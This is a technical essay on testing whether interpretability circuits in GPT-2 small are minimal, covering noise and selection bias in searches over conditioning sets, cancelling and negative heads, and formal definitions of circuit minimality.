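A head that has no effect on any prompt scores exactly zero for every K. Noise comes from heads that help on some prompts and harm on others. Even if such a head's true average effect is zero, its average over a finite sample usually won't be. If v's effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.2/√100 = 0.02.

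That figure applies when the analyst uses the same prompts with and without v, which cancels most of the variation between prompts. Variengien, who co-wrote the indirect object paper, reports that GPT-2 small's logit difference varies from prompt to prompt by around 30% of its mean, or about 1.07. With separate samples of 100 prompts, the difference between two values of F would have a standard error of about 0.15, four times the 1% threshold.

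Damaged circuits can vary even more. *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object* describes an experiment in which replacing activations that should not have mattered left a logit difference of 1.854 with a standard deviation of 2.127. An analyst should therefore measure the noise separately for each K instead of using the intact model's noise.

Suppose now that v's true effect is zero for every K, that each score has a standard error of 0.02, and that the scores are independent. The search reports the largest score in absolute value, which on average is

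0.02 × κ

κ is the expected largest absolute value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 1,000 sets, κ is 3.44, so the largest score averages about 0.07, nearly twice the 1% threshold of 0.036.

| Sets tried | Average largest score | Share of F(M) | Chance that v passes at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.038 | 1.1% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.055 | 1.5% | over 99.9% |
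| 1,000 | 0.069 | 1.9% | almost 100% |

Trying ten sets is enough to make a pass more likely than not. Trying all 33.5 million sets would raise the average largest score to about 0.11.

Real scores are correlated, because they all use the same prompts and many sets share most of their heads. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study a similar problem, in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the version that scores best. They treat each score as the sum of a true effect, an error shared by all candidates, and an error specific to that candidate. The shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins, so the more of the error candidates share, the less selection inflates the winner's score. The table therefore gives upper estimates.

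Inflation also affects heads that matter. Suppose v's true effect varies between sets with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the noise has the same standard deviation. By Hu and Tang's formula, the best of 1,000 sets will appear to give an effect about 0.09 above the average set, while the true difference is about 0.05. Such a head might rightly pass the test, but its published score would be too high.

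In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the winning instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the 16 questions used to select them than on new questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Using more prompts per score similarly reduces the gap in a search for K, but halving the noise takes four times as many prompts.

Noise matters mainly for scores near the threshold. A score of 0.04 could be due to chance if it were the highest of a few dozen tries. Chance can't account for an incompleteness score of 3.09, or for the 1.30 that head 0.1 scored with one hand-picked K.

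### Guarding against lucky sets

The simplest remedy is to choose K on one set of prompts and score it on another. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* shows how much this can matter with a simulation of 160 samples, each with 20,000 random features and a label unrelated to any of them. No method could truly beat 50% accuracy on this data, but selecting the features on all the samples gave a test accuracy of 91%. Selecting them on the training samples alone gave 45% to 56%. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists the mistake of selecting and testing on the same data as "circular analysis".

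New prompts are easy to generate for a task like indirect object identification, which uses 15 sentence templates and lists of names, places and objects. After the search, each head has one chosen K and one final score. To keep the risk of any false pass at 5% across 26 heads, a score must exceed 3.1 standard errors. If the standard error is 0.02, this cutoff is 0.062, which is too high for a 1% threshold. Using 400 prompts instead of 100 for the final scores lowers the cutoff to 0.031, just below the threshold.

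Fresh prompts remove the bias on average, but not the noise. When Hu and Tang rescored instructions on 64 unused questions, individual estimates of the gain were off by about 6 percentage points. Fresh prompts also remove the bias only if the analyst uses them once. If the chosen K fails and the analyst tries the next best on the same prompts, those prompts are now being used to select K. Senthil Kumar's procedure guards against this with three sets of prompts: 2,000 for ranking and training, 2,000 for choosing a circuit, and 1,000 used once at the end. Of 96 circuits chosen to stay within five percentage points of full accuracy, 91 still did so on the final prompts.

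Some of the fresh prompts should also use new wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes changes in a discovered circuit that come from a new sample of similar prompts from changes that come from rephrasing. It attributes the effect of rephrasing to the model itself, because different templates tend to activate different circuits. An analyst could search on 10 of the 15 templates and keep the other five for the final score. If a K reveals v on new prompts from the 10 search templates but not on prompts from the other five, the effect is probably real but limited to certain wordings.

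Another remedy, suggested earlier, is to run the same search on random heads from outside the circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses a similar control for single edges. It adds a random path to the circuit, assumes that the new edges do nothing useful, and measures the effect of removing one of them. Each control in that paper needs only one removal because there is no search for K, whereas here each control head needs its own full search.

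If v is no different from 20 control heads, it has a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of scoring higher than all of them. Keeping the total risk for 26 heads at 5% would take 519 controls, but GPT-2 small has only 118 heads outside the circuit. Counting each head at each token position as a separate control would supply more than 2,000. Some controls may be backups missing from the circuit, which would make the standard too strict. A control head that scores well even on fresh prompts is therefore worth examining before the analyst counts it as a false pass.

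The analyst can also raise the threshold to allow for the number of sets tried. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the acceptable risk of a false positive by the number of tests. For 1,000 sets and a 5% risk, a score must exceed 4.06 standard errors, or 0.081, which is 2.3% of F(M). For 26 heads with 1,000 sets each, it must exceed 0.095, or 2.7% of F(M).

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses the same correction, but with the opposite effect. It starts by assuming that an edge matters, so correcting for many edges makes it harder to call one superfluous. A search for K should instead start by assuming that v does nothing, so that the correction makes it harder for v to pass.

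Bonferroni is too strict when scores are strongly correlated. After a random search, the analyst can use a better method without running the model again, provided they have kept v's effect on every prompt for every K. They flip a coin for each prompt and, on tails, reverse the sign of v's effect on that prompt for every K. Using the same flips for every K preserves the correlations between sets, and the best score in the altered data shows what luck alone could produce. The analyst repeats this 1,000 times and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of these best scores exceed. The method assumes that a useless head is as likely to help by a given amount as to harm by the same amount.

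Greedy and gradient searches are harder to correct for because earlier results determine which sets they try next. A five-round greedy search scores 115 sets besides the empty one, but it could have ended at any of 68,406 sets of up to five heads. Dividing the significance level by 115 would be too lenient, and dividing it by 68,406 raises the bar to about 0.10. For these methods, it is better to score the final K on fresh prompts, because that is a single test regardless of how the search found K.

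## How the test can pass components that do no useful work

Fresh prompts and stricter thresholds guard against scores that are only noise, but a component that does nothing useful can get a high score even without noise. Niels and Iván showed this in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a LessWrong forum post from a mentored research programme in the winter of 2023–24. They invented two small networks, assumed a value of F for each subcircuit, and worked out which nodes would pass Wang and colleagues' test. Ablating a node in these networks means setting its output to zero.

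### A backup that rightly passes

The test works as intended in one of the networks. The task has two halves, each of which adds 0.5 to F. Node A does one half, and either B1 or B2 can do the other. B1 normally inhibits B2, which takes over if B1 is removed.

| Subcircuit | F |
|---|---|
| A, B1, B2 | 1 |
| A, B1 | 1 |
| A, B2 | 1 |
| B1, B2 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.5 |
| B1 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 0.5 |
| none | 0 |

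All three nodes pass, each with a score of 0.5:

| v | K | F(C \ K) | F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B1 | {B2} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 | {B1} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With K empty, B1 and B2 both score 0, like the components of the OR circuit.

The smaller circuit {A, B1} is just as faithful, and both its nodes pass too. It isn't complete, though, because removing B1 lowers its F to 0.5, while the full network still scores 1 without B1. Niels and Iván think there are arguments both for and against requiring a circuit to include its backups.

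### A pair of nodes that cancel out

In the other network, node A solves the task alone. A second node always outputs +1, a third always outputs −1, and the output node adds all three values. The answer is right only if the sum equals A's output.

| Subcircuit | Sum at the output | F |
|---|---|---|
| A, +1, −1 | A | 1 |
| A, +1 | A + 1 | 0 |
| A, −1 | A − 1 | 0 |
| A | A | 1 |
| +1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
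| +1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 |

(The post gives no value for the empty circuit, but its remarks imply 0.)

Removing either −1 or +1 alone from the full circuit lowers F from 1 to 0, so each node passes with K empty and the highest possible score. Removing both leaves F at 1, so two of the three nodes are superfluous even though the circuit meets the minimality criterion. Conditioning doesn't cause this, since both nodes also pass the unconditional test.

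Signed scores don't expose the pair either, at least with K empty, because each node's effect is then positive. The effect of −1 changes sign once +1 is gone:

effect of −1 given K = {+1}: F({A, −1}) − F({A}) = 0 − 1 = −1

Each node is useful only for undoing the harm the other would do. Removing either node alone lowers F by 1 (D = 1), but removing both leaves F unchanged (D = 0), so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. In the AND circuit it was −1, because removing both components did as much damage as removing one. An analyst who removed each node alone would think both seem essential, but would then see performance recover when both were removed.

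The check is to remove components in pairs and look for any pair where removing both does less damage than removing either one alone. A 26-head circuit has 325 pairs, so this takes little compute. Anyone who has already tested each component with every other one in K has the numbers needed. For example, Prakash and colleagues' pair ablations could have revealed cancelling pairs within a group without extra runs.

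Testing pairs of nodes isn't always enough. If the extra nodes output +2, −1 and −1, removing any one or two of them leaves an error, and only removing all three is harmless. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the same general point and offers definitions of minimality that require removing groups. A graded metric, which measures the size of the error, makes such groups easier to find. Removing the +2 node creates an error of 2, and removing each −1 node then reduces it by 1. If F is all or nothing, it shows no progress until the last of the three is removed.

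The example also depends on zero ablation. Mean ablation would replace the constant +1 with its own average, which is +1, so neither node would have any effect and both would fail. Mean ablation doesn't help if the outputs vary. For example, if the two nodes output x and −x, where x varies across prompts and averages zero, mean ablation is the same as zero ablation and both nodes pass again. Repeating the test with a second ablation value therefore detects such pairs only if their outputs are constant.

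In practice, a pair might not cancel perfectly, and the remainder could hurt performance slightly. Niels and Iván say that {A} would then be more faithful than the full circuit. But {A} would be slightly less faithful by Wang and colleagues' definition, because it would outperform the model it is meant to match. An analyst who judges circuits only by how closely they match the model could therefore have a small reason to keep the useless pair.

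### Cancellation in real models

Something similar happens on a larger scale in the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit leaves out 13 of the 26 heads. Each of the 13 passed the minimality test, yet the circuit matches the full model more closely without them. This is partly because their effects cancel. Removing the two negative heads alone raises F to 4.07, and removing the other 11 as well brings it back towards the model's 3.56.

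This doesn't make the 13 heads superfluous. Eight are backups, and they matter once the name movers have gone. A group that costs nothing to remove from the intact circuit may be a backup for something else, so the joint check needs a conditioning set too. For a group S and a set K outside it, the quantity to measure is

F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ S))

For S = {+1, −1} in the toy network, this is 0 for both possible choices of K, the empty set and {A}. For the backups in GPT-2 small, it should become clearly positive when K contains the name movers.

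*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026, a different Wang from the one behind the indirect object circuit) reports opposing groups of heads in three Pythia models. Each prompt gave four pairs of digits labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is over 7", and the model had to label a fifth pair. Wang picked out heads that respond to the labels and tested each one's direct effect on the answer. Wang called the heads that supported the correct label "writers" and those that opposed it "cancellers", then ablated each group on 500 new prompts.

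In the 410-million-parameter model, on one family of rules, zeroing the eight writers lowered the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 0.25, and zeroing the six cancellers raised it by 0.29. Zeroing all 14 changed it by 0.00 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.07) and raised accuracy from 54.6% to 57.6%, so on these measures the model did at least as well without them.

The cancellation was less exact under mean ablation, where removing both groups lowered the advantage by 0.17. In the other five combinations of model and task, removing both groups lowered the advantage under either method. The models were barely better than guessing, with accuracies between 54.6% and 60.8% on a choice of two labels, so heads may behave differently on a task that a model has mastered.

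Unlike the toy pair, Wang's groups have nearly additive effects (−0.25 + 0.29 is close to the joint result), and removing the cancellers alone helps. A signed test would therefore detect the cancellers but miss the −1 component in the toy network.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a writer and its erasers in a four-layer model. One head in the first layer writes a vector to the residual stream, and six of the eight heads in the third layer together remove about 91% of it. Unlike the toy nodes, the erasers respond to the writer's output. When the researchers hid that output from them, most of the erasure stopped. Removing the writer should therefore leave less of a harmful remainder than removing +1 does.

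The erasure also doesn't show that these heads are useless. Components in between can read the vector before the erasers remove it, a step the toy network lacks. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the erasure serves to free up room in the stream for other information. To find out whether the seven heads are needed, an analyst would have to remove them all and measure performance, which Janiak and colleagues did not do.

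Opposing outputs are common. Earlier work found that the outputs of neighbouring layers partly oppose each other in five of seven model families. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) tested whether the later layer was specifically cancelling the earlier layer's output. They replaced that output with a random vector of the same size and ran the later layer again. In the nine models that showed cancellation, the later layer opposed the real output only 1.11 to 1.26 times as strongly as the random one. Most of the opposition came from the activation function, which makes many "closed" neurons pass on a small negative copy of their input. Two components with opposing outputs are therefore worth testing together, but the opposition alone is poor evidence that they form a pair.

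Of the circuits from the retrained models, 19 were small enough for Senthil Kumar to test every subset of edges. In 11 of them, no smaller subset kept the accuracy within tolerance. The worst of the other eight had 12 edges when three were enough. These figures don't show how common cancellation is, because an edge can also be removable because it contributes very little. Senthil Kumar suspects that the pruning often stopped too early, while accuracy was still flat.

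### How finely the network is divided

Whether the cancelling pair passes also depends on what the analyst counts as a component. Suppose +1 and −1 are merged into one node, O, which always outputs 0. Then F = 1 for both {A, O} and {A}, so O scores 0 when K is empty. When K = {A}, F = 0 with or without O, so O scores 0 again. O therefore fails for every K, even though the merge doesn't change what the network computes.

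Here, a circuit that fails minimality with two nodes passes with three, although one would expect a finer division to expose more superfluous parts.

Niels and Iván also try a different split, adding a node Σ that sums +1 and −1 and passes the result to the output. They give Σ a low score because removing it removes the whole pair, but this reasoning holds only when K is empty. When K = {−1}, the +1 gets through and F is 0, and removing Σ as well raises F to 1. The absolute score is therefore 1, and Σ passes. A signed test would reject Σ because its signed effect is −1 for this K and no other K makes it positive.

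In real models, the choice often concerns token positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each edge in GPT-2 small matters at each position in the indirect object task. They ranked the edges once by adding up the sizes of each edge's scores, and once by adding the signed scores across positions first, so that positive and negative scores could cancel. Of the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, while using the same method on different samples of prompts changed only 3.9%. These scores are gradient estimates, not ablations, but they suggest that merging positions can hide substantial effects.

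Bayat Makou and colleagues encountered the same kind of cancellation when comparing circuits for different inputs. It kept them from separating differences in which edges a circuit uses from differences in the text positions where it uses them.

The finer division can be better in such cases. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit difference at one position and subtracts 0.5 at another, and the effects are additive. Ablating the head at every position gives a score of 0, so it appears to do nothing. Ablating it at one position at a time reveals both effects, one of which is helpful. In the toy network, by contrast, the merged node gives the right answer.

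The symptom of this problem is a verdict that changes with the unit of analysis, so analysts can check for it by repeating the test with larger or smaller units, such as whole layers or heads at single positions. When the parts pass and the whole fails, the signs of the parts' effects help explain why. If each part has a positive effect on its own, as +1 and −1 do, the parts may only cancel each other, and the analyst should try deleting the whole unit with several choices of K. If one part helps and another harms, the analyst can keep the helpful part and test it separately.

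### Harmful components that pass

A component can also pass by making the circuit worse. In the circuit {A, −1}, F is 0 because the output is off by one. Removing −1 raises F to 1, so −1 has an absolute score of 1 and passes. Node A also passes, with K = {−1}, because removing A after −1 lowers F from 1 to 0. The circuit therefore meets the definition of minimal, although it fails the task completely and would work perfectly without −1.

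The test gives worse results without the conditioning set. When K is empty, A scores 0 because F is 0 with or without A. An analyst who used absolute scores and removed nodes one at a time would keep the harmful node and delete A, the only useful one.

This circuit would fail a faithfulness check, since the full network scores 1. In a larger circuit, helpful components can offset a harmful one and keep the total close to the model's. A symptom of this is that F rises when v is removed, as it did for head 9.6. Reporting the signed effect for every K tried checks for this. In {A, −1}, the effect of −1 is negative when K is empty and 0 when K = {A}, so no choice of K shows it helping.

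However, a negative effect is measured with a particular K and may not hold for another, so one negative score is weak evidence that a head is harmful. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of every head in four Llama 3 models by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They trained these numbers to improve the models' predictions, starting from ten different random points. Across the tasks, 84% of heads counted as helping or interfering in at least one run. On syntax and commonsense questions, almost no head interfered in every run, and in most models fewer than 5% helped in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

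### Do negative heads belong in the explanation?

Wang and colleagues kept the two negative heads in their circuit and speculated that such heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

*Copy Suppression* provides evidence for keeping components that hurt performance on a task by showing what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on text like GPT-2's training data, and it lowers the model's average loss. It hurts performance in the indirect object task because the repeated word happens to be the right answer. The paper argues that a method that finds only helpful components can't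 explain the model faithfully.

The opposing view is that an explanation of how GPT-2 small gets "Mary" right should leave out any head that makes "Mary" less likely, whatever that head does on other text. Removing Wang's cancellers improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task, so these heads cause some wrong answers as well as lowering the model's confidence in right ones.

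Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) accept both aims in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, and measure each separately. They score circuits of many sizes on a scale where 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the intact model. CPR is the area under the curve of score against circuit size, so it rewards performance. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, so it rewards a close match to the intact model.

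With every head ablated, GPT-2 small's logit difference on the indirect object task is close to zero, so the indirect object circuit without its negative heads would score about 4.07 / 3.56 = 1.14. The extra 0.14 would count as a gain under CPR and as an error under CMD.

Neither CPR nor CMD settles whether a given negative head belongs in a circuit. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) note in *Slaying the Hydra* that CPR rewards circuits for overshooting the model. According to Edin and colleagues, CMD penalises methods that correctly give negative components high absolute scores, because those methods put the components into their smallest circuits, which then perform badly.

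The case for keeping negative heads is stronger when the claim is about the model's whole behaviour, because a circuit without them overshoots the model. Even then, a circuit diagram should list them separately, with the sign of their effect, and give F with and without them.

The label should also name the task, because heads that are harmful on one task can be useful on another. One of Wang's canceller groups, identified on the number rules, helped the same model produce antonyms, and zeroing it lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56.

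## Comparing with stricter tests: single removal, group removal and smallest size

A component passes the conditional test if removing it matters in at least one situation, however artificial. One stricter test requires that the circuit fail when any single component is removed, another that it fail when any group of components is removed, and a third that no smaller circuit exist. Many circuits that pass the conditional test fail these, including the indirect object circuit, and the stricter tests don't allow backup components.

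### Four definitions of a minimal circuit

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* sets out four definitions of increasing strictness. All of them start from a pass-or-fail criterion for faithfulness, such as a logit difference within 0.5 of the full model's. A faithful circuit is

- **quasi-minimal** if it has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful,
- **locally minimal** if removing any single component makes it unfaithful,
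- **subset-minimal** if removing any group of components, of whatever size, makes it unfaithful,
- **cardinally minimal**, or smallest, if no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer components.

The weakest definition comes from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*.

Each definition implies the one before it, as long as the empty circuit is unfaithful. A smallest circuit can't contain a smaller faithful one, so it is subset-minimal. A group can consist of one component, so a subset-minimal circuit is locally minimal. Every component of a locally minimal circuit is essential, so at least one is.

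A toy network from the same paper shows that the four definitions differ. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. Six nodes feed an output that computes their XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so two nodes with equal values cancel. Node v1 copies x2, v2 and v3 both copy x1, v4 and v5 both compute x1 XOR x2, and v6 is always 0. The network therefore outputs x2. Ablating a node sets it to 0.

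The smallest faithful circuit is {v1}. The circuit {v2, v4} also outputs x2, because its two copies of x1 cancel, but neither node outputs x2 alone. It is therefore subset-minimal, although it is twice as large as necessary. In {v1, v2, v3}, removing any one node gives a wrong output, but removing v2 and v3 together does not, so the circuit is only locally minimal. The circuit {v1, v6} is only quasi-minimal, since v6 does nothing.

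(The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit, {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, doesn't separate the two weakest definitions. Removing any one of its five nodes gives a wrong output, so it is locally minimal too.)

### Where the conditional test fits

Let F be 1 for a faithful circuit and 0 for an unfaithful one. If C is locally minimal, then F(C) = 1 and F(C \ {v}) = 0 for every component v, so every component passes the conditional test with K empty and a score of 1.

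All of a circuit's components can pass this test without the circuit being locally minimal or even quasi-minimal. In the OR circuit, each component passes when K contains the other, but removing either one alone doesn't break the circuit. A quasi-minimal circuit can also contain a component that fails. For example, {v1, v6} is quasi-minimal, but v6 scores 0 for every K.

The table also includes the network in which A does half the task and either B1 or B2 does the other half. A circuit counts as faithful only if it does both halves.

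| Circuit | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Smallest | Every component passes conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {v1} | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {v2, v4} | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| {v1, v2, v3} | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| {v1, v6} | yes | no | no | no | no |
| {A, B1, B2} | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| OR circuit | no | no | no | no | yes |

With a graded metric, the link between the two tests is weaker. Suppose the tolerance is 0.47 logits and the circuit already falls 0.46 short of the model. Removing a head that contributes 0.02 logits then makes the circuit unfaithful, so the head counts as essential under local minimality. But its minimality score is 0.6% of F(M), below Wang and colleagues' 1% threshold.

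### Necessary and relevant components

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction for a classifier's inputs. It defines an explanation as a set of input features whose values are enough to fix the prediction, but would not be if any feature were removed from the set. A feature is necessary if it appears in every explanation and relevant if it appears in at least one. In one example, the explanations are {1, 3} and {1, 4}, so feature 1 is necessary, features 3 and 4 are relevant but not necessary, and feature 2 is irrelevant.

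Their paper doesn't discuss circuits, but its reasoning applies to them if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Components correspond to features, and the subset-minimal circuits inside C correspond to explanations. Removing v alone tests whether v is necessary, and the conditional test, still using a pass-or-fail F, tests whether v is relevant. The network with the backup has two subset-minimal circuits, {A, B1} and {A, B2}, so A is necessary, and B1 and B2 are relevant but not necessary.

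The proof for the conditional test has two halves:

1. Suppose v belongs to a subset-minimal circuit Z inside C. Let K be everything in C outside Z. Then C \ K is Z, which is faithful, and removing v from Z makes it unfaithful. So v passes.
2. Suppose v passes with some K. Then C \ K is faithful and C \ (K ∪ {v}) is not. The faithful circuit C \ K must contain a subset-minimal circuit Z. If Z lacked v, it would lie inside C \ (K ∪ {v}), and monotonicity would make that circuit faithful as well. So Z contains v.

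A single removal shows whether a feature is necessary, but deciding whether it is relevant can take far more computation. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of features. Their proof uses features that are either on or off, so it also covers components that are either intact or ablated. A method that always finds a revealing K quickly in a large circuit is therefore unlikely to exist. This is a worst-case result, so particular circuits may be much easier. For decision trees, deciding relevance takes only polynomial time.

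### What the stricter checks cost

Monotonicity also makes subset-minimality easier to check, because testing the removal of each component on its own is enough to show that no group can be removed. Suppose C is locally minimal but contains a smaller faithful circuit C′, and let v be any component of C that C′ lacks. C \ {v} contains C′, so by monotonicity it is faithful, which contradicts local minimality. Without monotonicity, the analyst may have to test every subset.

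| Definition | What the analyst must test | Tests for the 26-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | single removals until one breaks the circuit | at most 26 |
| Locally minimal | every single removal | 26 |
| Subset-minimal, monotonic criterion | every single removal | 26 |
| Subset-minimal, otherwise | every subset | about 67 million |
| Smallest, without shortcuts | every smaller set of GPT-2 small's 144 heads | about 10^28 |

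Finding a minimal circuit is a separate problem from checking whether a given circuit is minimal. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, Adolfi and colleagues use a binary search. They put the components in some order, remove the first half, and then remove more or fewer depending on whether the rest is still faithful, until they reach a component whose removal makes the circuit unfaithful. For 144 heads this takes eight tests. To find a locally minimal circuit, an analyst can go through the components repeatedly, deleting each one the circuit can lose and stay faithful, until a whole pass deletes nothing. In the worst case each pass deletes one head, and the total is 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 tests.

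To find a smallest faithful circuit, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full model destroys faithfulness. If the criterion is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is a smallest faithful circuit. In the backup network, {A} and {B1, B2} are blocking sets, so a smallest circuit needs A and either B1 or B2. Finding such a collection is NP-complete, but existing solvers can often do it in practice. Blocking sets also help in the search for K. If {B1, B2} is a blocking set but neither member is one alone, then removing K = {B2} first shows that B1 is needed.

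The paper also gives a criterion that requires the circuit to match the model on every input in a continuous region, whatever values the ablated components take, as long as those values could arise in that region or a wider one. This criterion is guaranteed to be monotonic provided that values from different inputs can be combined freely. Adding a component to the circuit then only fixes its value to one that the criterion already covers, so a faithful circuit stays faithful.

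Certification is slow and has so far worked on small image classifiers, not language models. For the part of the criterion that concerns inputs, certifying a circuit on the CIFAR-10 image dataset took about 50 minutes, while a search that checked only sampled inputs took less than a second. The certified circuits were slightly larger, averaging 19.2 filters against 16.5. But the circuits from the sampled search stayed within tolerance across the whole input region in only 46.5% of cases, and in 9.5% on another dataset. With the full criterion, a single pass of deletions sometimes produced a circuit as small as the lower bound from blocking sets, which proves that no smaller circuit exists.

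Ordinary measures of faithfulness aren't monotonic, so adding heads to a circuit can make it less faithful. Wang and colleagues' simpler 13-head circuit is within 0.1 logits of the model, but the 26-head circuit that contains it is 0.46 away. With a tolerance of 0.2, only the smaller one is faithful. For language models, then, showing that no single component is superfluous doesn't show that no group is. The cancelling pair is the simplest counterexample, and the paper uses a similar pair to prove that its pruning methods can stop too early.

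### Completeness against strict minimality

A full backup is a component that the intact circuit can lose without any change in performance. Any circuit that includes one therefore fails local minimality, and with it subset-minimality. Leaving the backup out can make the circuit incomplete. The backup network has three faithful circuits, and none of them satisfies both requirements:

| Circuit | Locally minimal | Complete |
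|---|---|---|
| {A, B1} | yes | no: without B1 it scores 0.5, and the full network scores 1 |
| {A, B2} | yes | no: without B2 it scores 0.5, and the full network scores 1 |
| {A, B1, B2} | no | yes |

The same conflict arises with the 26-head indirect object circuit, which isn't subset-minimal at any tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.46 logits or more, the circuit is faithful, but so is the 13-head circuit inside it. If the tolerance is tighter, the 26-head circuit isn't faithful. The larger circuit is still preferable because it tracks the model much better when researchers knock out whole classes of heads.

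The conditional test is one way to meet both aims. It requires only that each component matter for some K, so it allows backups and excludes components that never do anything. However, it also allows the cancelling pair.

Another way is to keep the strict definition but change the criterion. Subset-minimality works with any pass-or-fail criterion, so an analyst could replace faithfulness with completeness and ask whether C contains a smaller complete circuit. This gives the right answer for both problematic toy networks. {A, B1, B2} passes because every smaller circuit is incomplete. The circuit with the cancelling pair, {A, +1, −1}, fails because {A} is complete on its own. {A} matches the full network when A is intact, and both score 0 when A is removed.

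Single removals aren't enough for this version. As Niels and Iván point out, deleting components can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one, so completeness isn't monotonic either. The analyst would need F for all 2^26 subcircuits of a 26-head circuit, and for the full model with each of the 2^26 possible sets removed. Computing these roughly 134 million values would take about 16 days at the speed assumed earlier, twice as long as scoring every head with every K. More fundamentally, the indirect object circuit has incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, so it isn't complete to begin with by any reasonable tolerance.

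### An unconditional test of single edges

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies a single-removal test to edges. For an edge e in a circuit C, the researchers measure

δ(e, C) = average over prompts of |score of C − score of C without e|

To judge whether this is large, they compare it with δ for edges that should be useless, which are those on the randomly added paths described earlier. They collect 10,000 reference values for each of the two GPT-2 small circuits and 1,000 for each of four others.

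The null hypothesis is that edge e has a larger effect than more than 90% of the reference edges. If the test rejects this at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, e counts as superfluous, and a circuit with at least one superfluous edge fails.

With 10,000 reference values and a circuit of 100 to 1,000 edges, an edge counts as superfluous if its effect exceeds fewer than about 89% of those values. The threshold is therefore relative, and an edge with a very small effect can pass if the reference edges have almost none. Wang and colleagues' 1% threshold is the same absolute effect in every case.

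The formula also differs from Wang and colleagues' score in how it treats mixed effects. Suppose an edge adds 0.2 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 0.2 on the other half. Its δ is 0.2, because the formula takes the absolute value before averaging. Wang and colleagues' score averages first, so the effects cancel and the result is 0.

Three of the six circuits clearly passed. Two were in transformers that researchers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known in advance. The third continues repeated text in a two-layer model. The indirect object and greater-than circuits failed. GPT-2 small uses the greater-than circuit to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

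The paper contradicts itself about whether the sixth circuit passes. This circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python docstring, the text that describes a function. The main results table and the discussion say it passes, but an appendix says that only the repeated-text circuit and the compiled ones pass, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the reference edges. The table's caption defines a tick as a rejection of the starting assumption, which here would mean failure, while the text treats a tick as a pass. The main text also says that a few of the docstring edges can be removed without loss, and attributes the pass to reference effects that are all close to zero. The test should be rerun before this circuit is cited as an example of a minimal one.

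By removing edges cumulatively, the researchers could delete about half of the greater-than circuit's edges with the same faithfulness, compared with about 20% for the indirect object circuit. This is stronger evidence than the single removals, because if two of the deleted edges had been each other's only backup, deleting both would have lowered faithfulness. But it doesn't show that the deleted edges are useless, since they could still be backups for edges that remained.

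### Two verdicts on one circuit

All 26 heads of the indirect object circuit pass the conditional test, yet the circuit fails the test on edges. It is tempting to attribute the difference to K, but the tests also differ in other ways:

| | Conditional test of heads | Unconditional test of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | attention head | connection between two components |
| K | chosen for each head | always empty |
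| Replacement value | average over prompts with three unrelated names | activations from one matching prompt with other names |
| Effect | size of the average change | average size of the change |
| Threshold | 1% of F(M) | larger than 90% of edges on random paths |
| The circuit passes if | every head has one K with a high enough score | no edge is clearly superfluous |

The unit alone could produce both verdicts, even with K empty in both tests, because a necessary head can have superfluous connections.

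There is also little evidence that the heads needed K to pass. If the circuit's own F was 2.62, the five heads with a published value for removal alone all exceed the 1% threshold with K empty, as shown earlier. The published numbers aren't enough to tell whether most of the other heads needed K, although backups are the obvious candidates.

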